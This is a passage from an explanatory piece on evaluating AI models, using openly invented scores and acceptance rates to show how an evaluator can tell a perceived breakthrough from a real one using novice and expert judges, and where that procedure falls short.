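Suppose novices report that the middle one of three models was a breakthrough. The invented figures below show what an evaluator might find if the jump was perceptual or if it was real. The objective test gives partial credit and is scored from 0 to 100. Novices have a standard of 55 points and experts 65, with noise of 3 points for both groups.

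| Case | Measurement | Old | Middle | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual jump | Objective score | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| | Novices accept (%) | 5 | 95 | over 99.9 |
| | Experts accept (%) | under 0.1 | 5 | 95 |
| Real jump | Objective score | 50 | 68 | 70 |
| | Novices accept (%) | 5 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| | Experts accept (%) | under 0.1 | 84 | 95 |

The novices' verdicts are almost the same in both cases, and even with 50 answers from each model an evaluator could easily fail to tell the cases apart. The experts agree with the novices in the real case, but in the perceptual case they see the breakthrough in the new model instead of the middle one. Ten answers from the middle model would usually be enough to show the difference, since the experts would accept about eight in the real case and probably none or one in the perceptual case.

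The experts' choices between pairs point the same way:

| Pair | Newer model picked, perceptual jump (%) | Newer model picked, real jump (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old and middle | 99 | over 99.9 |
| Middle and new | 99 | 68 |

Comparing the old and middle models is of little use, because the middle model wins almost every time whether it is 10 points better or 18. Comparing the middle and new models shows whether the jump was real, because if progress was even, the new model should beat the middle one as clearly as the middle one beat the old. If the evaluator had compared only the two models on either side of the supposed breakthrough, the choices would have seemed to confirm a real jump whether or not there was one.

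If the experts' standard were 80 points, they would reject nearly every answer from all three models in both cases, so their verdicts wouldn't help the evaluator tell the cases apart. A poor objective test could also mislead the evaluator. Suppose the middle model made a real jump in a skill that the test doesn't cover, so the scores rose evenly. Novices and experts would then agree on the middle model even though their standards differ by 10 points. If they agree in this way, the evaluator should doubt the test before blaming the judges.

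### What the procedure can't settle

A real jump and a steep response can occur together. In the real case above, the middle model gained 18 points on the test, and the novices' acceptance rose by 95. The models caused the jump in the score, but there is no single correct way to divide the rise in acceptance between the models and the novices' steep curve. The procedure also can't determine which scale is right.

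Evaluators can't apply this procedure to many past episodes. It requires either the old models or their saved answers to the same questions, and companies sometimes withdraw models, as happened with GPT-4.5.

The hardest cases are answers that no available judge can check, such as a ten-year plan for a company or an argument at the edge of a scientific field. These answers have no objective score, and there are no experts whose standards are in the right range. When judges choose between pairs of answers, their choices may reflect only style. Planting flaws tests whether judges catch the kinds of error the evaluator thought of, but a very capable model may make other kinds. Such cases may become more common. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure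 as they improve.

In this situation, judges could miss a real leap or mistake a more polished style for one. Some answers can be checked later, for example when a forecast comes true or fails. Until then, an evaluator can establish that judges respond differently to two models, but not which model is better.
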